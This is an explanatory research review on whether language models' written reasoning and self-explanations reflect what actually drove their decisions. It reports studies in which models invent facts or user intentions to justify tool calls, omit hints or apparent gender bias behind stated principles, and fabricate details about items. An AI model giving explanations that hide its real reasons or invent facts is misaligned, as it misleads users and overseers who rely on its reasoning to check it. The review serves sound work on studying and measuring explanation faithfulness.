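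When steering changed a model's decision, the model often wrote new reasons for it. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it considered the same mismatch but decided to set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases where steering made this model call a tool on the first benchmark. In 53 of them, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call.

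These results show that activity along this direction can change the decision, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its rationale, so it could also have affected the decision by changing the reasoning. The same intervention made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases with thinking on but only 29% with thinking off, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the effect.

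Probes also don't yet provide a general detector of unfaithful text. Using probes, Angdembay and colleagues partly separated faithful from unfaithful rationales for wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B (AUC 0.67) and for correct answers in Qwen-2.5-7B (AUC 0.70). But probes trained on correct answers didn't work on wrong ones, and vice versa. The samples were small, so this doesn't prove that the two kinds of unfaithfulness have different internal causes.

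### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 medical papers. They consider a rationale faithful only if its steps are correct, the answer depends on those steps, and the text discloses all the relevant causes.

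The design of language models may make it difficult for a written explanation to report how a model reached its answer, because a model performs many computations in parallel while a written argument presents one step after another. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a memorised pattern for numbers of roughly that size with more exact arithmetic. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

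The studies of hints and reversed questions support the claim that a rationale alone is not enough to show how a model reached its answer. A model can argue coherently for an answer without mentioning the hint that changed it, or defend two incompatible answers with arguments that each look reasonable. A reader would need a second response, either to the prompt without the hint or to the reversed question, to notice these problems.

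The evidence that unfaithfulness is the norm is weaker. The acknowledgement rates of 25% and 39% that Barez and colleagues cite depend heavily on the hints and the grader. Young found rates of 75% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1 with more explicit hints. Reasoning models rarely contradicted themselves on reversed comparisons, and DeepSeek-R1's text and activations developed together on hard science questions.

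Because models compute in parallel, a written rationale will usually be incomplete. But Barez and colleagues accept that a rationale doesn't have to match the computation one-to-one, and an incomplete one may still help an observer predict the model's other decisions. It is harder to decide which causes the text must include. If a professor's opinion changed the answer, most readers would want to know, even if every step of the chemistry was correct.

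Their requirement that the answer depend on the stated steps is also hard to apply. They regard a statement as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would not change the model's answer. But Angdembay and colleagues found that correct answers were less sensitive to deleted steps when people considered the rationales faithful.

Barez and colleagues recommend keeping chain of thought as a means of communication and checking it with causal tests, such as editing the steps or changing the model's activations. They also acknowledge the view that an unfaithful rationale can be useful. If a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case but explains it with sound textbook medicine, a doctor can still check the explanation against the patient's record. The rationale needs to be valid for this purpose, but validity isn't enough to tell the doctor whether a colleague's suggested diagnosis in the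 notes swayed the model. A more direct test is to remove the suggestion and ask again.

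## Whether explanations help others predict the model's decisions

If an explanation reports what a model relied on, it should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

Suppose a model reads the record of a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure, and decides that he doesn't have heart disease. An observer sees the record and the decision, then predicts what the model will decide about a second man whose record is the same except that he is over 60. The observer predicts again after reading the model's explanation of its first decision. If the explanation gives the first man's age as the main reason, the observer can expect a different answer for the second man. If it mentions only cholesterol and blood pressure, the observer will probably expect the same answer,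 and will be wrong if the model's decision depended on age.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this test into a score, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG is the share of the possible improvement in observers' prediction accuracy that the explanations produce. It is 1 if they make every prediction correct, 0 if they make no difference and negative if they make predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so NSG is 0.0955 / 0.275, or 34.7%. The same 10-point rise gives a higher NSG when observers start out more accurate. A rise from 50% to 60% gives 20%, while a rise from 80% to 90% gives 50%.

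### Gains on ordinary cases

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except in the moral dilemmas, each pair consisted of two existing dataset records that differed in one or two features. The staff-turnover records were synthetic, while the others described real people. Five AI models acted as the predictors.

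Explanations improved predictions of all 18 models' decisions. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models had more predictive explanations, but size made no consistent difference among the proprietary models.

The gain depended heavily on the predictor. The table pools the results for all 18 models. A false change is a prediction that the model will switch its answer when it doesn't.

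| Predictor | Accuracy without → with explanation | NSG | False changes without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% → 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% → 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% → 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% → 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% → 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% → 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% → 11.8% |

Without explanations, the weaker predictors expected far too many switches. Some of their improvement with explanations may therefore have come from seeing a firm argument for the first answer, which would lead them to predict fewer switches even if they learned little from it about how the model decides.

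To check whether any plausible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model family that had given the same answer. NSG was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations in all five families. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, and Claude's focused on her low salary for her age and education. When the researchers switched to an employee with longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five predictors predicted both models' answers correctly with the models' own explanations and incorrectly with the swapped ones.

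The paper presents this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. However, the borrowed explanations produced roughly 90% of the gain. A model could also have the advantage without observing its own decision process. If it associates short service with leaving, that association could shape both its decisions and what it writes about staff turnover in general.

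### Explanations that point the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. This definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

The clearest example is a moral dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car can continue into a barrier, killing the two male doctors, male executive and other man inside, or swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude cited a principle against active measures that cause direct harm, and GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people.

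The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else the same. The stated principles still favoured continuing, but both models chose to swerve. In both versions, they spared the women. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a switch. But the matching pattern suggests that gender influenced the choice, though neither explanation gave it as a reason.

Explanations were least predictive on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes data. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning its explanations made predictions considerably worse. Elsewhere, though, misleading explanations didn't usually hide social bias. In the income data, they were more common when education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference.

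### No gain on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They studied explanations mostly using real user conversations in which a model had done something unexpected. An AI investigator edited the prompt in various ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to give a range from the minimum to the maximum, although the code produced a different range.

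Predictors had to judge whether an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if by at most 15. The investigator had thought the ineffective edits worth trying too, so predictors couldn't dismiss them as implausible.

Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to explain their own behaviour. The explanations did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict what the models would do. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations based on the investigator's experiments. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models' confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour were often wrong. Believing these claims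 did more harm to strong predictors, which could already judge well from the conversation.

The researchers also tested for privileged knowledge by training two small models on the same records of how prompt edits had affected one of them. The model predicting its own behaviour did no better than the other. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' result, because these models learned to answer yes-or-no questions about edits and didn't write explanations.

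### People and other kinds of explanation

Explanations did little to improve people's predictions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026). The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, an NSG of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With about 700 questions in each condition, the accuracy gain could be due to chance. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but they could also distract. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

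AI predictors gained much more in the same study, by about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Before seeing explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, probably because predictors could decline to answer and lost credit when they did. Part of the gain may therefore come from guessing more often.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared models' written reasons for their own answers with feature attributions, which identify influential parts of the input by altering them and seeing how the output changes. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

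| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

More fluent wording didn't make the attributions more useful, and isolated words gave the predictor too little context. The large gain from chain of thought is harder to interpret because both questions concerned the same passage, so reasoning about one could contain facts that helped answer the other. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other models' answers. Most of the useful information was evidently about the passage and not specific to Llama.

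For the Qwen3 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, short explanations were more predictive of the models' decisions than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

### How cases and predictors change the result

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the kinds of cases tested. A heart-disease record lists a dozen or so features, and an explanation that discusses the main ones will often cover whatever differs in the next record. In a long conversation, almost anything could have caused the decision. Karvonen and colleagues asked a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But when they moved the show from first to last in the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the stated reason would not have expected the order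 to matter.

Even among similar records, explanations become less useful as the records differ in more features. Mayne and colleagues found that NSG for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as they allowed up to one, three and then five features to differ.

Selecting cases where explanations are likely to fail can reverse the result. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula on questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. NSG was −19.0% for Gemma-4-12B and −8.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, although the confidence interval for Qwen3.5-9B included zero. If an explanation leaves out the hint, a predictor has little reason to expect a different answer once the hint is removed.

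The effect of training also depends on the cases tested. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helped a predictor anticipate their answers. For gpt-oss-120b, this improved detection of a planted cue's influence by about 35 points on a measure that also penalises false alarms, but it improved predictions on more general related questions by only about 2 points. For the general questions, Hase and Potts chose cases where the model and predictor disagreed about the correct answer, so the predictor couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer.

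That shortcut can make an explanation look useless even when it contains relevant information. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked AI predictors to imitate text classifiers. Half of each classifier's labels in the test sets were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only a task description and the class names, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions, with the clearest gains on difficult distinctions such as anger versus annoyance.

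The study is more informative about predictors than about self-explanation, because a separate model, not the classifiers, wrote the rationales. The researchers tried to block the shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0", but this created a new shortcut, in which the best-scoring explanation simply revealed which class each label stood for.

Predictors' accuracy without explanations can also change for reasons unrelated to the explanations' quality. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that training a Llama model to follow its own stated rules raised the accuracy of predictors without access to those rules from 73.0% to 78.5%. If accuracy with the rules were 85% both before and after training, NSG would fall from 44% to 30%, even though the model followed its rules more closely. The two main studies also used different comparisons. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues'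 predictors saw only the first case and the model's answer, while Karvonen and colleagues' predictors saw the model's full response, which may already have contained much of what an explanation would add.

The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore compatible. Explanations can show the usual criteria a model applies to familiar records and still leave out the unusual cause of a surprising mistake. The unfavourable results matter more to an observer who wants to catch such mistakes.

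### Predictable decisions can be wrong

Even a perfect NSG would show only that observers can predict the model's decisions. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in everyone over 50 and in no one else, and states this rule in its explanations. An observer could then predict every decision, even if the rule misdiagnosed 45 of 100 patients. Conversely, a highly accurate model could explain every diagnosis with "the overall clinical picture", which would not help an observer predict its decisions.

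Something close to the first situation occurred in Mayne and colleagues' study. Gemma 3 27B's explanations had an NSG of 34.9%, almost the same as GPT-5.2's 34.7%. But across the six datasets with known outcomes, Gemma's decisions were right only 49.5% of the time on average, compared with about 67% for GPT-5.2. On staff turnover, Gemma was right 33.8% of the time, so reversing every decision would have raised its accuracy to 66.2%. The researchers had chosen groups of similar records with different outcomes, which probably made the tasks harder than usual.

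The models' stated confidence wasn't a reliable guide to whether their decisions were correct either. Pooled across all 18 models, explanations raised accuracy in predicting a model's decisions by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. But the high-confidence decisions were correct 57.3% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the low-confidence decisions, which were much rarer.

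## Explanations and decisions scored on the same cases

An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions even when those decisions are wrong. But someone relying on a single decision usually wants to know whether a sound explanation makes that decision more likely to be right. Researchers can find out by scoring explanations and decisions on the same cases.

### Four possible outcomes

Each decision is right or wrong, and each rationale is valid or invalid. Suppose two models each make 100 decisions and get 75 right.

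| | Model A, valid rationale | Model A, invalid rationale | Model B, valid rationale | Model B, invalid rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 60 | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong decision | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

A reader who accepts only decisions with valid rationales will be right in 60 of 65 cases (92%) with model A and 60 of 80 (75%) with model B. For model B, this is no better than ignoring the rationales. Model B would still have the higher average score for explanation quality, because 80% of its rationales are valid, compared with 65% of model A's.

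The models differ only in the share of wrong decisions that come with a valid rationale, which is 20% for model A and 80% for model B. This is the most informative figure because it shows how often checking the rationale would miss an error, but it has to be compared with the share for right decisions, which is 80% for both models. Checking rationales therefore helps separate right decisions from wrong ones for model A but not for model B. It wouldn't help for model A either if only 20% of its right decisions had valid rationales.

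Most classifications and rankings depend on weighing evidence, so a rationale can contain only true claims and still support the wrong answer if it omits evidence or gives some of it too little weight. A mathematical proof is different because true premises and correct steps guarantee a true conclusion.

### Judging whether an image is persuasive

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted these four outcomes for four small open models that can read images. Each model received an AI-generated image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and decided whether the image conveyed the message persuasively. Four people had rated each image from 0 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings into votes, allowing for how generous each rater usually was, and kept images on which at least 75% of the votes agreed. This left about 823 examples for training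 and 206 for testing, and no message appeared in both sets.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images, for which chance is 50%.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-3.5 | Gemma 3 4B | LLaVA-1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 63.2 | 65.2 | 61.7 | 50.6 |
| Untrained, rationale first | 61.9 | 56.9 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| Trained on labels, direct answer | 74.6 | 73.7 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
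| Trained on labels, rationale first | 69.1 | 64.3 | 65.7 | 65.8 |
| Trained on varied rationales, rationale first | 75.1 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 72.5 |

Writing a rationale first lowered the scores of three of the four untrained models by 1.3 to 8.3 points, and of all four models trained only on labels by 5.5 to 9.4 points. The fourth untrained model, LLaVA, scored near chance with or without a rationale because it classified almost every image as persuasive.

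For the last condition, a larger model from the same family wrote the training rationales after being told the correct label. Its instructions varied in whether they called for opposing evidence and whether they focused on the whole scene or specific details. Models trained on this mixture did about as well as models trained on labels alone. The gains for Phi and Gemma were only just statistically significant, based on five training runs. Training on rationales therefore removed the accuracy loss from reasoning but added little accuracy beyond that.

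Correcting the training rationales didn't reliably help either. In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 remove unsupported claims and faulty reasoning from them. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.8 points for Phi and 0.5 for Gemma, but fell by 1.3 for Qwen and 1.6 for LLaVA. People found one image with a message about cleaning windows unpersuasive. Its original rationale focused on a despairing person in a messy room. The corrected version added the filthy windows and cleaning supplies, which were in the image but weakened the case that it was unpersuasive. The two versions of the training rationales also differed in the amount of text, so the corrections may not explain all of the changes in accuracy.

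The researchers counted a rationale as valid if the image supported its claims and the decision followed from it. The table shows the share of valid rationales before and after training on varied rationales.

| Model | Valid when the decision was right | Valid when the decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.7% → 82.2% | 64.7% → 80.9% |
| Phi-3.5 | 71.1% → 71.5% | 57.8% → 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.8% → 80.3% | 40.0% → 80.5% |
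| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 50.7% → 83.1% | 41.4% → 74.7% |

After training, 74% to 81% of wrong decisions had valid rationales, so these models closely resembled model B. The trained Qwen model was right in 74.8% of all cases and in 75.2% of cases with a valid rationale. Keeping only decisions with valid rationales would have raised accuracy by about 5 points for Phi and LLaVA before training, but by no more than about 2 points for any model after training. Training improved both the decisions and the rationales, but it made the rationales less useful for spotting errors by Phi and LLaVA.

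Two features of the study make the figure of 74% to 81% less alarming. Persuasiveness is partly a matter of taste, so some decisions that the study counts as wrong may be defensible. The study also defines validity leniently. The grader checked what a rationale said about the image, not whether its judgment of persuasiveness was correct, and most images contain true details that support either answer. However, a reader who checks a rationale against the image is making much the same check as the grader.

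### Relevant objects as proof of persuasiveness

For the coffee message, one model cited a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine and answered that the image was persuasive, although people had found it unpersuasive. The image did show a coffee machine, but the model did not explain in its rationale why seeing it would make anyone want to brew coffee at home. Lee and colleagues call this a message-relevance shortcut, in which a model treats the presence of relevant objects as enough to make an image persuasive.

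They write that models often rely on this shortcut, but among untrained models it appeared in 64.6% of Phi's "yes" answers, 20.5% of Qwen's, 13.9% of LLaVA's and 1.8% of Gemma's. All four models said "yes" too often, including Gemma, whose "yes" answers were right 53.4% of the time, so the shortcut can't be the general cause of this bias. In Qwen, the shortcut was as common among all "yes" answers as among the wrong ones, so it wasn't a sign of error. Training on varied rationales cut Phi's rate to 25.7% but raised Gemma's to 4.4%.

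The study used three measures of what it calls faithfulness:

- **Groundedness:** an AI grader decides whether the image supports the rationale's claims.
- **Consistency:** an AI grader decides whether the decision follows from the rationale.
- **Sensitivity:** GPT-5 turns the rationale into instructions for weakening the evidence it cites, an image editor carries them out, and the model judges the edited image. The rationale passes if the model gives its original decision a lower probability.

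Groundedness measures whether a rationale is valid, and consistency measures whether it agrees with the decision. Only sensitivity tests whether the cited evidence affected the decision, so it is the closest of the three to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg defined it. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Measure | Untrained | Rewarded for correct answers | Trained on varied rationales |
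|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Consistency | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

Training on rationales improved the text but lowered sensitivity in three of the four models. Gemma's sensitivity rose from 63.4% to 69.3%, although the paper states that the untrained version scored highest for every model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training encouraged models to cite more details, including some that mattered less to the decision.

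An edit unrelated to the decision should lower the decision's probability about half the time by chance, and control edits did so in 46% to 49% of cases. The average of 65.7% is better than chance but far from showing that the cited evidence always mattered. Some failures may come from the editing itself, since human judges found that only 74.9% of edits changed persuasiveness in the intended direction.

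### Correct definitions and wrong classifications

A model can also state a general rule correctly and then misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of it, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, which it recognised when asked.

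The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would represent chance. They did not double the failure rates for writing and editing, which were both 0.40. The reported figures therefore make classification look like the hardest of the three tasks, although it had the lowest error rate.

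The gap between 5.8% wrong definitions and 27.5% wrong classifications is still large. But a model can often reproduce a textbook definition from its training data, while classifying a new example requires judgment. Experts labelled the psychology examples, which were Reddit posts, and people might also disagree about how to classify them. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they didn't measure human error rates on the same questions.

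They also tested whether models were consistent by asking each to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later classify it. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about 32% of cases, compared with 2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 23.5% of the examples supplied by the researchers, almost as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24.5%). DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from January 2025, were the newest models in the study, so these error rates should not be applied to models from late 2026.

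### Puns, where faulty reasons reveal errors

In some tasks, it is harder to make a valid argument for the wrong label. In a pun, one word, or two that sound alike, must carry two meanings that the context supports. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025) spoiled existing puns by replacing the key word, for example changing "dragon" to "wyvern" in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon". GPT-4o performed best overall of the seven models, but it rejected only 33% of the spoiled puns in which the substitute sounded like the original word.

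The models had to name the two words and their meanings whenever they classified a text as a pun. Five native English speakers examined 80 misclassified texts from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80 errors, the context didn't support a meaning the model had named. In 50, the two words weren't similar enough for wordplay. A reader who checked these rationales could have caught many of the errors, as with model A.

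When the models correctly identified a pun, most also named the right words, though Qwen2.5 and Mistral were worse at this. Asking for the words and meanings also improved pun detection for most models, by an average of 3% over a prompt with only examples. Rationale quality therefore seems to track decision quality more closely for puns than for persuasive images, probably because the definition of a pun gives a reader something specific to check.

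### Right decisions with faulty reasons

Lee and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct answer, whatever the rationale said. One model trained this way described a first-aid kit held by a police officer as a gift box, but still correctly judged the image unpersuasive as a message about preparing for emergencies. In another response, a model argued that an image about flammable items near a stove was persuasive, then answered "no", which was correct.

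In one set of results, the decision was correct for 27 of 31 rationales with unsupported claims (87%) and 17 of 21 rationales that contradicted the decision (81%). Both shares are higher than the best balanced accuracy that this training achieved with any of the four models (71.5%). The sample is small, but faulty rationales in it did not indicate wrong decisions.

The same split appears in a recommender trained to rank short videos. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) represented each video only by a semantic ID, a short code derived from its description. The model never saw titles or captions, but it had learned about the codes partly from viewing records. It received the codes for a user's last 64 videos and 30 candidates, then wrote a rationale and ranked its top ten.

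Tang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rationales that Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote after reading the captions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for placing near the top a video that the user had engaged with. Written reasoning has worsened many other rankings, but this model scored 0.277 on NDCG@5, which covers the top five places. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.247 when it read the captions, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.256, and a random order scored 0.105. With 400 users, the researchers treat the three models' scores as equivalent.

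They then had Claude Opus 5 compare the trained model's rationales with Gemini's for 100 users. Claude judged each pair in both orders, and they counted a win only if the two verdicts agreed.

| Aspect of the rationale | Wins for the model that saw only codes | Wins for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs between candidates | 50 | 0 |
| Claims about individual videos | 0 | 66 |
| Description of the user's interests | 0 | 37 |

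Gemini also won on coverage and overall. It named nearly all of its ten ranked videos, while the trained model named about three. In one case, the video that the user had engaged with was third in the trained model's ranking and eighth in Gemini's. But the trained model justified its top choice as a recap of the wrong novel, one whose title appeared nowhere in the user's history or the list of candidates.

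The training probably encouraged such inventions. The model learned to imitate detailed descriptions without seeing the captions they were based on, and the later reward depended only on the ranking. Some of its arguments about trade-offs compare videos it has misidentified, so they may be well constructed but invalid.

Tang and colleagues suggest ranking videos from the codes and then writing the explanation from the captions of the top videos. This should make the descriptions more accurate, but the captions would not be an input to the ranking model, so the explanation could describe a video without showing why the model ranked it highly.

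### Right decisions with needless reasons

A rationale can also be accurate but longer than the decision requires. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a series of verification steps, typically more than ten, before labeling a claim as real or fake. They removed one step at a time and used a smaller model to measure how the probability of the label changed. The label became more likely without the step for 42.85% of steps in rationales for correct labels and 41.55% in rationales for incorrect labels.

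Wang and colleagues conclude that many steps are useless or even harmful. The evidence for harm is weak because most of the changes were close to zero. Even if the steps had no effect, random variation would make about half of the contributions negative. As with other deletion tests, a step can also appear useless because another step makes the same point.

They also report that only about 12.9% of the rationales for correct labels were sufficient within four steps. To count as sufficient, a shortened rationale must give the label 99% of the log-probability that the full rationale gives it. Because log-probabilities are negative, the published formula requires the shortened version to do slightly better than the full one. If the full rationale gives the label a probability of 90%, the shortened one must give it about 90.1%.

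Selecting rationales by the contribution of their steps produced better decisions. Qwen3-4B averaged 83.1% accuracy on four test sets after training on 200,000 selected rationales, compared with 75.8% after training on all 598,000 rationales with correct labels. A correct label therefore did not guarantee that a rationale was good training material.

Training on labels alone did much worse here than in the persuasion study. On one test set, Qwen3-4B trained this way was 40.5% accurate, while always answering "real" would have scored 66.7%. This suggests that the model learned a pattern that didn't transfer to the new claims, so the result may be weak evidence about the value of rationales in general.

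### How far AI graders can be trusted

AI graders produced most of the rationale scores in these studies, and the graders' reliability depended on the question. Lee and colleagues measured GPT-5's balanced accuracy against labels supplied by three of the researchers. It was 99.6% when GPT-5 judged whether a decision followed from a rationale, but 57.1% when it judged whether the image supported the rationale. GPT-6 Astra reached 80.1% on the second question with clearer guidelines and five examples.

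Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra on 300 new rationales. It accepted 247, and people agreed with 238 of those, or 96.4%. The researchers see this as support for using it to screen rationales. However, people accepted 271 of the 300, so approving every rationale would have matched their judgments 90.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also rejected 33 rationales that people accepted, out of 53 it rejected in total, and accepted nine of the 29 that people rejected.

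This strictness affects the study's main result, the share of wrong decisions with valid rationales, which ranges from 74% to 81% across models. Correcting for the grader's error rates would put the share between 75% and 93%, depending on the model and on which validation sample supplies the error rates. The correction assumes that the grader errs equally often on right and wrong decisions, which may not be true. In tests by Angdembay and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was much worse at detecting unfaithful rationales behind wrong answers than behind right ones.

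Claude Opus 5 gave stable verdicts in the recommendation study. Reversing the order of the rationales changed the winner in only one of 500 comparisons. Its verdicts on coverage also matched a program's count whenever the count had a winner. But a stable grader can be consistently wrong, and counting can't measure how well a rationale argues a trade-off.

Models with very different accuracy can receive similar scores for their explanations on a fixed scale. In the misinformation study, Qwen3-235B rated rationales from seven models. On one test set, the models' accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 85.0%, but their average ratings for informativeness ranged only from 3.92 to 4.20 out of 5. DeepSeek-V3.2 received the highest ratings for informativeness and readability, but its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 85.0% for the best small model that Wang and colleagues had trained. The ratings still bore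 some relation to accuracy, since the least accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, also received the worst ones. But Qwen3-235B had written some of the rationales used to train the small models, so it may have rated a familiar style more highly.

### Credit for explaining a decision

Even a perfect grader of validity could not tell whether a rationale gives the real reasons for a decision. Wang argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a plausible account of a choice doesn't earn credit for explaining it, and this applies here too. The trained persuasion models deserve credit for deciding more accurately and describing the images better. Crediting them with explaining their decisions would require evidence that the details they cite affected those decisions, and three of the four did worse on the image-editing test than before training.

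## How people and AI judges respond to convincing explanations

A model's explanation can warn readers that its answer is wrong only if explanations of wrong answers look worse than explanations of right ones. Explanations that make every answer more believable are persuasive but don't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. To separate these effects, researchers show people or AI judges a mix of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept.

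### False trust

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates, recruited online, to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an argument about such problems but usually couldn't solve them. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

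The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Trace:** DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning.
- **Summary:** a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided:** an argument that the answer was correct, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote afterwards.
- **Two-sided:** arguments both for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek-V3.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

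false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

Half of the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%. False trust depends heavily on the share of answers that are wrong. If DeepSeek-R1 had been right 90% of the time, the readers of two-sided explanations would have had a false trust of about 7% instead of 41%, even if they were no better at spotting errors.

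| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

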